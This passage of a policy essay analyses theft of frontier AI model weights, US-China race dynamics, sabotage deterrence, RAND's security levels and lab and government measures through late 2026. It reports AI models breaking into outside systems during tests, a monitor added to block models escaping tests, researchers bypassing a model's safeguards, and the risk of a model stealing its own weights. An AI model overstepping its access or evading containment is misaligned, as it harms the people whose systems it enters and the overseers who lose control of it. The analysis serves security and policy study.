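and China gets the new capability $sx$ months sooner than it would have. If $x$ is 6 and $s$ is a half, the lead grows by 3 months, but China also reaches any dangerous capability 3 months sooner. If $s$ is close to 1, racing adds almost nothing to the lead and mainly brings the risks forward.

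People who favour racing can reply that $s$ is well below 1, because a stolen model becomes outdated as its original developer builds better ones. They can also reply that theft doesn't remove the American advantage in chips.

The argument supports better security at least as much as slower research. Cutting $s$ from a half to a quarter would add 1.5 months to the lead, as much as raising $x$ from 6 to 9. It would also delay China's gain, whereas raising $x$ would bring it forward. The case against racing is therefore strongest if adequate security is impossible or will come too late.

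### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* gives the most detailed account of how a theft might unfold. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published the scenario in April 2025. It follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In mid-2026, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute and its best models are six months behind. The Chinese government starts to merge the country's AI research into one project, with a guarded site at a nuclear power plant.

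Chinese spies in the scenario already collect OpenBrain's training know-how. They also want the weights, but they expect only one chance to steal them, because OpenBrain would notice the theft and tighten its security. They have to choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one that they may be unable to steal.

In the fictional scenario AI 2027, the American company OpenBrain develops Agent-2, a model that makes its algorithmic research three times as fast as it would be without AI, and does not release it. China steals the model in February 2027. An AI system monitoring OpenBrain's network detects the transfer, and the company tells the White House. The president adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, the leading Chinese AI company. The attacks do little damage because China has already cut its main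 site off from outside networks. The United States and China both reposition military forces around Taiwan.

In the AI 2027 scenario, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain by August 2027 instead of six, but it progresses at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks compute. Two months also represent far more progress than they would have a year earlier, because OpenBrain's AI systems make algorithmic research 10 times as fast in June and 25 times as fast in August. At those speeds, two months correspond to roughly 20 to 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. If AI speeds up its own development this much, a theft can leave the follower fewer months behind even as the gap in ability grows.

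*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives the numbers behind this part of the scenario, using RAND's classes of attacker. Security level 4, for example, means a 95% chance of stopping a routine operation by a leading state agency that tries to steal the weights within two months.

| OpenBrain | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of best model, in terabytes | 8 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
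| Security level for weights | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5 |
| Staff who know the most important secrets | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, people leaking to China | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Later thefts become harder partly because OpenBrain closes many of the fast connections out of its data centres, so copying a 10-terabyte model would take more than three months. OpenBrain also needs fewer people once AI does most of the research, which reduces the chance that one of them is a spy. In a January 2025 poll that Dean uses, about ten security specialists put the chance of at least one foreign spy or coerced person among 200 carefully selected American researchers at 51%. If each person is an independent risk, that implies about 0.36% per person. At that rate, a group of 2,000 would almost certainly include at least one such person, while a group of 100 would have a 30% chance of including one.

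If frontier models compress as well as the small ones Brown and colleagues tested, the upload limit may be less effective than the scenario assumes, and a second theft might take less than a week.

In another poll, at an AI security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, 21 of 27 participants agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. People who attend such a workshop probably worry about AI security more than most.

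In July 2025, *AI 2027* added 1.5 years to its median forecast for an AI system that can do all of a laboratory's coding. In November 2025, it added a note that 2027 had been its most likely single year for human-level AI at publication, and that its median forecasts had been somewhat later. Presumably the theft would come later too, since China steals Agent-2 for its value in research.

The scenario's picture of 2026 matches events in some respects. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute and is about half a year behind in public models. Dean's figure for security at the end of 2026 is also close to the reported reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third level.

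AI models' hacking ability has improved faster than Dean expected. He predicted that the best internal model of December 2026 would succeed at half of the hacking tasks that take five top professionals five hours, or 25 hours of work. In spring 2026, Mythos Preview already completed AISI's 20-hour network attack more than half the time, although the comparison is rough because the test used a single undefended network.

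China, however, had not merged its laboratories by late 2026. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba were still separate companies with competing models. The scenario's date for the theft had not yet arrived.

### Secrecy and government control

After the theft in the scenario, everyone who works on OpenBrain's models needs a security clearance. The company sidelines or dismisses some foreigners, along with safety-minded staff who might become whistleblowers. Britain's AI testers don't learn about the new models, and by August the authorities are wiretapping employees. The fear of a theft could cause some of these changes even if no theft took place. Such a laboratory would look much like a military project to Beijing.

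Secrecy can alarm a rival even if it does not increase the lead. Suppose Chinese officials can see a public lead of 6 months, but can only guess that American laboratories hold back their best models for 3 to 12 months. If Chinese companies release theirs immediately, the true gap is between 9 and 18 months, and a cautious military planner would prepare for 18.

Laboratories could avoid some of this alarm, because they can guard weights without hiding what a model can do. A limit on how much data can leave a company's servers reveals nothing alarming, and the company can still publish the model's test results. Protecting training know-how is more likely to cause alarm, because it means security clearances, limits on what each employee can see, and fewer publications. A government that wanted strong security without frightening China could therefore protect weights first and keep announcing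 new capabilities.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could keep the rivalry in check. A state that saw its rival about to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) would sabotage the project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort with strikes on data centres. If both sides expect this, neither has much reason to try to build superintelligence. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

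MAIM's proponents present it partly as a prediction of what states will do anyway. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by repeating that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage.

Anthropic expects almost the opposite. In the 2028 scenario it favours, an overwhelming American lead deters aggression. Both views could be right at different times. A state may gain nothing by attacking once it is hopelessly behind, but it has a strong reason to attack sooner if it expects to be that far behind within a year. Anthropic's paper doesn't explain how a policy of extending the lead would prevent an attack during that earlier period.

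Hendrycks and colleagues want model weights secured mainly against rogue actors such as terrorists. That fits their theory, because MAIM only works if each superpower can find out what the other is building and sabotage it. Security good enough to keep out every foreign agency would weaken the deterrent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that mutual deterrence helps by slowing both sides down. But it warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. In *AI 2027*, the White House eventually asks the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centres.

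Security and deterrence conflict only partly, however. A laboratory could protect its weights well and still be open to sabotage, because an upload limit makes weights hard to copy but doesn't stop an attacker from corrupting a training run or cutting the power. A saboteur can't easily destroy a finished model, since the owner will have backups. The victim would mainly lose chips and time, and sabotage would be even less effective if another state had already stolen a copy.

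AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that states can't reliably see how far a rival's project has got. Suppose that there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is about to build a superintelligence. Spies would raise the alarm 80% of the time if it were, and 10% of the time if it were not. The chance that an alarm is correct would be

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 30\%.$$

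These numbers are invented, but when the event is rare, even fairly good spying produces mostly false alarms. A state that attacked on every alarm would usually attack a project that posed no such threat.

*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that such schemes also assume there is some level of AI progress that outsiders can monitor and interrupt, and that interrupting it would prevent smarter-than-human AI. Nuclear deterrence is easier in this respect because a missile launch is a clear event, while AI research advances gradually. A forum post, *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, goes further and claims that MAIM never reaches a stable equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour, and that its uncertainty invites miscalculation.

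Hacking alone may also be too weak to slow a rival much. The specialists polled in January 2025 judged that, for the United States to gain an extra month of lead within three months in a cyberwar, American AI would have to handle hacking tasks about 23 times as long as Chinese AI could. Dean therefore expects American sabotage to slow DeepCent by only 3% in April 2027 and 10% in August, rising to 40% in December, when the American advantage in hacking is about 50-fold. In his table, Chinese sabotage never slows OpenBrain by more than 5%, although one of his footnotes implies 10% for August. If these estimates are roughly right, a lead of half a year is not enough to do serious damage through hacking.

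China therefore probably would not turn to sabotage as soon as it could no longer steal. It could still hire American-trained engineers, distil public models and wait for its own laboratories to catch up, all at much less risk. In *AI 2027*, the country whose model was stolen retaliates with sabotage, not the country that stole it. But losing access could remove one restraint. A state with a spy inside a laboratory has a reason not to attack it, because the investigation might expose the spy.

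Data centres have already come under physical attack. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes how Iran deliberately targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026. Debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain, and customers in the region lost service. Iran later threatened the $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates but did not attack it. The strikes showed that cheap drones can reach very expensive computers. They are weak evidence of whether China would strike data centres in the United States, which has nuclear weapons and would probably treat such an attack as an act of war.

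### No declared American policy

States normally discourage an attack by making its consequences known in advance. According to *AI Security Priorities*, the United States has not done this for AI. A national security memorandum of October 2024 made the protection of American AI a top-tier intelligence priority, but the government has not declared how it would respond if China stole a model or sabotaged a data centre. Private companies own the models, the government has made no clear commitment to defend them, and no office is responsible for producing a policy. China might reasonably conclude that it would face only minor consequences for a theft.

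The paper's experts recommend a detailed classified policy and a shorter, deliberately vaguer public statement. Responses could include economic sanctions and diplomatic measures proportionate to the attack. The experts expect this to reduce attacks but not end them.

Punishment also depends on knowing that a theft has happened and who did it. In the January 2025 poll, participants gave the American government a 47% chance of learning within a month that a state had stolen frontier weights in 2027. *AI Security Priorities* says the government can usually identify who is behind a major cyberattack but finds it harder to prove this in public. A threat to punish sabotage is probably more credible, because the victim is more likely to notice the damage. Washington might also hesitate to threaten severe punishment for the kind of spying it does itself.

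A public threat that names certain AI systems as strategic assets could also confirm to rivals that the systems are valuable and that the government considers them vulnerable. The experts think the government should still have a policy, but word it carefully because of this risk.

### Chinese fears of American spying

China also has reason to worry about losing secrets. In 2014 newspapers published documents, leaked by Edward Snowden, showing that the National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's network and copied source code. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information about China's progress. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had been made to hand in their passports.

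American spies would gain less from stealing Chinese weights than Chinese spies would from stealing American ones, because China's models are behind and many are free to download. China's restrictions on staff therefore make more sense as a way to protect know-how and keep engineers from leaving for better-paid American jobs than as a way to protect weights. The Journal also reported a fear that the United States would detain executives and use them as bargaining chips.

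Dean expects China to worry more about sabotage than about theft. In his forecast, China does little to hide its methods while it is behind, then isolates and monitors its researchers once it has the stolen model and fears an American attack. The polled specialists gave a Chinese project of 200 selected researchers a 32% chance of containing a spy or coerced person, compared with 51% for an American one.

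This difference in incentives may not last. In its 2028 paper, Anthropic observes that Chinese laboratories seem to be moving away from open models and keeping their best ones private. American agencies would then have more to steal, as Greenblatt predicted, and Beijing would have more reason to impose restrictions like those OpenBrain adopts in the scenario. Each government's measures could frighten the other, even if described as defensive.

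### Could mutual theft steady the rivalry?

If both sides stole freely, neither could get far ahead, so neither would have to fear the other suddenly gaining a decisive advantage. Spies would also learn what the other side was doing, which should reduce false alarms. Weak security has some appeal for someone who thinks the greatest danger is one country dominating the other.

But most of the thefts would be from American labs while the best models and most of the secrets are American. The American lead would also fluctuate. In the worked example, with a theft every 4 months, it would swing between 1 and 5 months. Washington could not plan around a lead that might shrink by 4 months overnight, and every discovered theft would bring demands for retaliation.

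A smaller gap between the two countries makes domination by either one less likely, but it may not be safer overall, because it also creates the close race that Anthropic expects to discourage caution. Which danger is worse depends on how likely either country is to gain a decisive advantage, and nobody has good evidence on that.

The United States and China could get the benefit of better information without theft. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with each other's means of checking compliance, such as the spy satellites each used to observe the other's missiles. An equivalent for AI would let each country learn how large the other's training runs were and what its models could do, without getting the weights.

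### Theft during an agreed slowdown

Such information would matter most if the two countries agreed to slow down, which *AI 2027* presents as unlikely. In its scenario, China is behind and approaches American diplomats about an arms-control treaty, but makes no progress because the US government would rather extend its lead. Anthropic takes the opposite view, that talks go best when the United States is far ahead. A large lead does give China more reason to negotiate, but it also weakens the United States' own incentive to do so.

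If the two countries did reach an agreement, weak security could undermine it. Inspectors might detect a forbidden training run by its use of chips and electricity, but a theft needs no training run. In the worked example, China could improve its best model by 8 months without doing anything inspectors would detect. Knowing this, the United States might refuse to agree to stop while it had a finished internal model that China could steal.

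A freeze on new models would also preserve the stolen copy's value. Normally its advantage over China's own models would run out after 8 months. If both countries stopped training new models for two years, it would stay 8 months ahead of China's models throughout that time. The same would be true of a copy held by a criminal group or a third country that had signed nothing.

A freeze on training makes theft less dangerous in one respect, because a thief who kept to the ban could almost match the leader but not overtake it. The leader could then respond to a theft without rushing to build a stronger model. It would lose that reason for restraint if the thief secretly trained the stolen model further, which takes much less compute than training from scratch and is therefore harder for inspectors to detect. An agreement that limited only the largest training runs would not cover this further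 training.

The two countries could use a slowdown to improve security, which a race leaves little time for. But the weights would be most exposed at the start of the slowdown, before those improvements were made. In Dean's forecast, even a top-priority government effort takes about 12 months to move from the third level of security to the fifth. If a freeze began before that work was done, a determined state could still reach the files containing the most valuable models.

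## How well are the laboratories guarded, and what would state-proof security take?

RAND defines five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, one for each of its five classes of attacker. In late 2026 the leading American laboratories were probably close to SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. When RAND published the levels in 2024, it wrote that SL5 was not yet possible.

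### The five levels

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures (each level includes those below it) |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by several people for sensitive access, an insider-threat programme |
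| SL4 | Routine operations of leading state agencies | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, encryption of weights during use, occasional integrity tests of staff |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, extremely reliable suppliers only |

SL1 and SL2 are mostly ordinary good practice. RAND leaves insiders out of SL2, although it calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, the laboratory deals with insiders mainly by giving fewer people access to the weights and making the weights hard to copy even for people with access. It also pays an elite outside team to attack its systems, and shows that team its designs and code.

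SL3 and SL5 differ largely in what the defender can still trust. A criminal group may know one unpublished flaw in a widely used program, while a leading state may know many, so from SL4 upwards the most important controls have to be in hardware. At SL5, the weights are kept on a network that is connected to the outside world only when a product needs the weights.

RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer had an even chance of stopping an attack, $n$ layers would stop it with probability

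$$1 - 0.5^n,$$

or 75% with two layers, 94% with four and 99.6% with eight. The even chance is invented, and real layers are rarely independent, because one bribed administrator may be able to open several of them. A forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine would get a thief past all eight.

### The first SL5 standard

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) made a first attempt to turn the fifth level into detailed requirements. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from laboratories, government and data centre companies. The task force's goal is that by 2028 or 2029 laboratories will be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The acknowledgements include the head of information security at OpenAI and the deputy head at Anthropic, though being listed doesn't mean that they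 endorse the text.

The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It is meant mainly for a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, because an internal model would then be worth more than anything the laboratory sells.

The laboratory would run its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights would stay in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building. Only tested and signed code could run there, so researchers could not experiment interactively on the machines that hold the weights. Hardware would limit how much data could leave each enclave, and larger transfers would have to go by encrypted disk.

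The buildings would follow the rules for rooms where American officials handle secret intelligence. They would have no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes required them. Two authorised people would have to be present at all times. The racks holding the most sensitive models would need shielding that cuts the power of radio emissions ten-billion-fold (100 decibels), because a spy can reconstruct information from the signals computers give off.

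Secure chips are harder to obtain. Thiergart and colleagues want weights to stay encrypted until they are inside the AI chip, and they want the chip to block access from its host computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's processor for part of this protection, and makers of commercial chips don't claim to protect them against physical attack. A laboratory that wants better chips has to persuade the manufacturer before the design is finished.

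Customers can't reach the isolated network, which is a large commercial drawback. A laboratory could train a model there and let its own staff and AI agents use it, but it would have to copy the weights to a less secure data centre before selling access. SL5 in this form therefore protects a model only until its commercial release, though that is the period when a stolen copy would be worth most.

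Thiergart and colleagues haven't set a number for the data cap, and they don't know whether encrypted long-distance links can be made safe from a leading state. If they can't, a laboratory might be unable to train one model across several sites. Nobody has a reliable way to detect training data that an attacker has poisoned. The draft also contains no specific measures against an AI model that tries to steal its own weights, although many of the defences against spies would help.

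The team working on the SL5 standard is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier laboratories, according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. A workshop agenda from NIST (2026), the American standards agency, lists the SL5 draft alongside a RAND standard for SL3, which is closer to what companies could adopt now.

### What the companies promise and claim

Anthropic has published the most detailed commitments. It ties its security to what a model can do, and its strongest current models have protections it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3, on Anthropic's own scale, not RAND's). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside review, quotes the list of attackers this standard covers, which includes criminal groups, corporate spies, employees and state programmes using broad, untargeted methods. The list does not include a state operation aimed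 specifically at Anthropic.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October 2026, Anthropic promises to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It wants to have central records of all its critical development work by January and to use AI to search them for signs of theft or sabotage. It claims that its current measures protect well against most attempts to steal weights, but says it can't guarantee how they would perform against future attackers.

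Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. Thiergart and colleagues think a laboratory needs SL5 at that point, which could come months before Anthropic's deadline for a much less demanding set of improvements. Anthropic says it hopes to finish those early.

OpenAI describes its security measures more than the level of security it is aiming for. For Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" in hacking, OpenAI announced stronger protection and encryption of the weights, restricted network access and a pause on any internal work that did not meet the new rules. It did not say which class of attacker these measures would stop, so outsiders can't tell which RAND level they meet.

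The other three companies' 2025 frameworks differ widely in ambition. Google DeepMind recommended protection in line with SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research, one level below the task force's answer for the same case. xAI claimed that it could already prevent theft by motivated non-state attackers, which would put it at around SL3 if true. Meta promised to let only a small number of experts use a model that posed a critical risk, and to prevent the model's theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. A company could use the commercial condition to avoid most of SL5.

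### What outsiders have found

No independent body publishes security ratings of the laboratories, so there is little outside evidence of how well they are guarded. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, but it relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah.

The report does fit an earlier estimate. In *Security*, a talk that May, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might be doing some SL4 work, and that others were well behind. If both estimates are right, the leading companies advanced at most one level in a year and a half, while AI systems' hacking ability improved much faster.

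Accounts from inside OpenAI also suggest slow progress. Five people told reporters that employees had warned management about security since before ChatGPT came out in 2022, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects, whereas RAND recommends compartmentalising training know-how. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. The critics are unnamed, but their complaint about code access is specific, and OpenAI could easily refute it if it were false.

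TIME's *Exclusive Report* describes a 2025 study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government. Gladstone visited a large data centre with former members of special forces and concluded that every leading AI data centre was vulnerable to Chinese espionage. It also said it had learned of an attack on a top technology company's AI data centre in which someone stole intellectual property. It didn't name the company or say what was stolen, so we can't tell from this claim whether anyone has stolen weights.

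### What changed in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic changed how they run their models because of the incidents of summer 2026. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its records. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had entered real computer systems in three incidents, during tests that an outside company had accidentally left connected to the internet.

OpenAI at first stopped its frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let each kind of work resume after checking it. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company separated risky work from the internet more strictly, removed shared services that an intruder might exploit and gave fewer accounts permanent privileges. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models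 it planned to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

Anthropic had begun much of its security work in April, when it decided that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It put security ahead of other work, including research. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding weights, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and temporarily stopped developing most new features. After the July disclosures, it added a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test, and paused some training for several weeks.

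Most of the summer measures are meant to contain models, but some also help prevent theft. An AI agent that can't open an outside connection can't send weights to a foreign server, whether it acts by itself or under an intruder's control. The measures were less useful against break-ins elsewhere in the company. Although most of Anthropic's teams had met their security targets by early summer, Cathedral's testers still got into its Slack through business software in October. They did not reach the weights, as one would expect if Anthropic had concentrated on protecting the machines that hold them.

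### What security costs

OpenAI says the new requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that monitoring alone takes about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. According to The Indian Express, an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security in August, though that figure comes from one unnamed person.

Isolating a laboratory's networks would be a greater burden. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that this was feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main systems under extreme security and was running test workloads to measure the loss of productivity, but it has published no figure. It said it had not focused on physical security to match. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, so it may have come to see isolation more favourably.

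In terms of the lead, the cost depends on how much a laboratory slows down and what a thief could do with its model. If security slows progress by a share $c$, the laboratory loses $12c$ months of progress a year. In the worked example in which China could keep training the stolen model at the American pace, one theft gave it a lasting gain of 8 months. Security then protects more of the lead than it costs if it lowers the yearly probability of such a theft by more than

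$$\frac{12c}{8}.$$

A hypothetical slowdown of 10% would set the laboratory back 1.2 months a year, and to justify this, security would have to lower the probability of theft by at least 15 percentage points. If China could only use the copy, it would make no lasting gain, so protecting the long-term lead would not justify any slowdown. The argument for security would then depend on the harm someone could do with the model before it went out of date.

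Each company also has less reason than the country does to give up speed for security. A laboratory that slows by 10% immediately loses ground to its American rivals, while those rivals share the benefit of keeping its model out of China. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote of this competition that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". A rule that applied to every laboratory would remove much of the problem.

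RAND's experts particularly disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's compromise is to let many people use a model through software that never shows them the file. The experts also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some thought very effective and nearly free, and others thought useless and harmful to legitimate work.

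Securing buildings and chips takes time, even with plenty of money. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, points out that secure data centres take years to build while models improve in months. Edouard Harris of Gladstone told TIME that companies could end up with dozens of sites that nobody can upgrade to the necessary level of security. Some parts for new sites come mostly from China and have waiting times of several years. A laboratory that waits for proof of a serious threat may therefore have to protect its most valuable model in a building designed for ordinary cloud computing.

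RAND expects that companies will need help from the national security community, which knows how other states attack, to reach SL5. The government could also vet staff more thoroughly and supply encryption devices that it doesn't sell to ordinary companies. Thiergart suggests rewarding security with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules, which would partly make up for the delay.

### Screening foreign-born staff

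American laboratories depend heavily on researchers from abroad, many of them Chinese. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and a growing number now stay there to work. Thiergart says that non-citizens make up a very high proportion of the laboratories' technical staff, and that the companies couldn't replace some of them. Her figures are informal. One is that perhaps 70% of xAI's technical staff are East Asian, but people's ethnicity is not evidence of their citizenship or loyalty.

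Insiders are nevertheless a real weakness in the laboratories' security. Linwei Ding copied Google's files for months before anyone noticed. The Saudi suspect in the bugging of OpenAI's conference room was one of the company's engineers. According to a court filing reported by The Indian Express, he also used an AI tool for employees to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He has not been convicted. A state can also pressure someone who does not want to spy, for example by threatening relatives who still live there. Chinese authorities can do this more easily to a person with family in China, so a laboratory that ignored foreign ties altogether would overlook a real danger.

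Broad suspicion has also done harm. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his American security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. He went to China in 1955 and led the development of its missiles. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department's China Initiative pursued Chinese economic espionage but also prosecuted academics, and several of those cases collapsed. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published in 2023, 61% said they had thought about leaving the country. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, and those who had thought about leaving may not go. But China would gain from even a modest outflow of AI researchers, who would legally take their knowledge of how to train models with them.

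Suspicion is also an inefficient way to find spies. At the 0.36% risk per person implied by the January 2025 poll, a laboratory with 2,000 researchers would have about seven spies or people under coercion. If a check caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else, dismissing everyone it flagged would remove about six of the seven and about 100 honest researchers. The 90% and 5% rates are invented, and real loyalty checks could well be less accurate.

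The SL5 draft bases screening on a person's role. Every employee fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for government clearances, and the checks are stricter for jobs closer to the weights. People in sensitive roles must report foreign contacts, whatever their nationality. This is fairer than a rule based on origin, and it would also cover an American with debts or a grievance. But a company can consult only the sources the law allows, so it will usually learn less about someone who grew up in China than about someone from Ohio. Thiergart and colleagues list equivalent screening for non-citizens among their unsolved problems, along with state privacy laws that may restrict monitoring in California and Illinois.

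Government clearances would fill some of this gap, but Thiergart considers the process too slow for the industry. She would treat anyone who wants to work for the American side and can pass a new kind of check as an asset. Laboratories can make up for imperfect screening by limiting what any one person can do. Requiring two people to approve each sensitive operation works against spies of any nationality, and better monitoring of uploads might have stopped Ding in his first month without excluding Chinese engineers.

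### Can a model in daily use be safe from a leading state?

Some of RAND's experts claimed that no system could seriously obstruct a top-priority operation by a leading state, while others thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone. The pessimists have good reasons. A company has to decrypt a model's weights to run it, and staff have to repair the machines and update the software. Defenders have to protect every route because an attacker needs only one. RAND itself said in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

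A company under commercial pressure may also adopt a weaker version of a security measure and count it as the full measure. The SL5 draft allows a laboratory's own security chief to certify its buildings, but also asks whether such a certificate would mean much.

Even if most of this is right, there is still a good case for stronger security. Thiergart claims that laboratories can make attacks much more expensive and gain time, not that they can protect themselves perfectly. RAND estimates that a top cyber power can carry out more than 100 routine (OC4) operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. A routine operation might be enough to steal the weights from a laboratory at SL3. At SL4, China would probably have to use a top-priority operation and give up some other target. SL4 could therefore prevent many thefts even if SL5 turned out to be unattainable.

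Slowing the break-in also helps, but in a different way from an upload limit. If breaking in takes a year instead of a month, the state can steal models less often, but it still gets the newest one when it succeeds.

Any delay also gives a laboratory more time to notice an intruder, but laboratories have not always noticed quickly. The earliest incident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 had happened in April. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman, criticises the company for missing it for about three months and for not starting its review until two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic had been checking only a sample of its test records, and the incident took place on another company's systems, so it does not directly test how well Anthropic monitors its weights. But three months is about as long as the strict upload limit in the earlier example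 would delay a thief.

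## What have the two governments done about it?

American laboratories mostly decide for themselves how well to guard their models. As of early December 2026, no federal law set a minimum level of security for the weights of commercial models. The federal government can prosecute thieves, restrict exports and share intelligence, and it did all three in 2026. But most of its new measures aimed to stop foreigners from using or imitating American models, which does little to stop anyone from copying the weights.

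### Criminal law

The main American law against stealing trade secrets for another country is the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. The maximum prison sentence is 15 years for stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government and 10 years for stealing one for commercial gain. The weights of a closed model would very probably count as a trade secret if the laboratory had taken reasonable measures to protect them.

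The act works best against insiders, because they usually live where American police can arrest them. Even then, proving a link to a foreign state is hard, as prosecutors found when the judge threw out Linwei Ding's espionage convictions. Hackers in China are much less likely to face trial. In 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with breaking into American companies, and none has stood trial.

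Prosecution also comes after the loss. A court can order a thief to delete a file, but it can't check whether another copy exists in Beijing. About two years passed between Google's discovery of Ding's uploads and his conviction, while the stolen model in the earlier worked example was useful for about eight months. A trial may deter other engineers, but it won't reduce what China gains from a theft that has already happened.

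The legal status of distillation is unsettled, and Lohn is unsure whether even the Economic Espionage Act or digital copyright law covers it.

### The rule on exporting weights

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control weights directly. Its January 2025 rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The rule also limited how much computing power most countries could import.

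A licence requirement can stop an American company from selling its weights to a Chinese buyer or copying them to a badly guarded data centre abroad, but it can't stop a spy from stealing them. The threshold also didn't reliably cover the leading models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ calculations to train. Its estimates for later models are more speculative, but they put Grok 4 well above the limit and GPT-5, one of the leading models of its year, below it.

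The Trump administration dropped the whole rule, including its control on model weights, in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it. The law firm Mayer Brown describes the decision as a policy of not enforcing the rule. Allies that faced limits on computing power had strongly criticised the rule.

### The directive to Anthropic

A year later the Commerce Department used export law in a new way. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Three days later the department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person, including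 its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried could write the same code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. If the results are correct, the directive didn't keep these abilities from China, because a Chinese model already had them.

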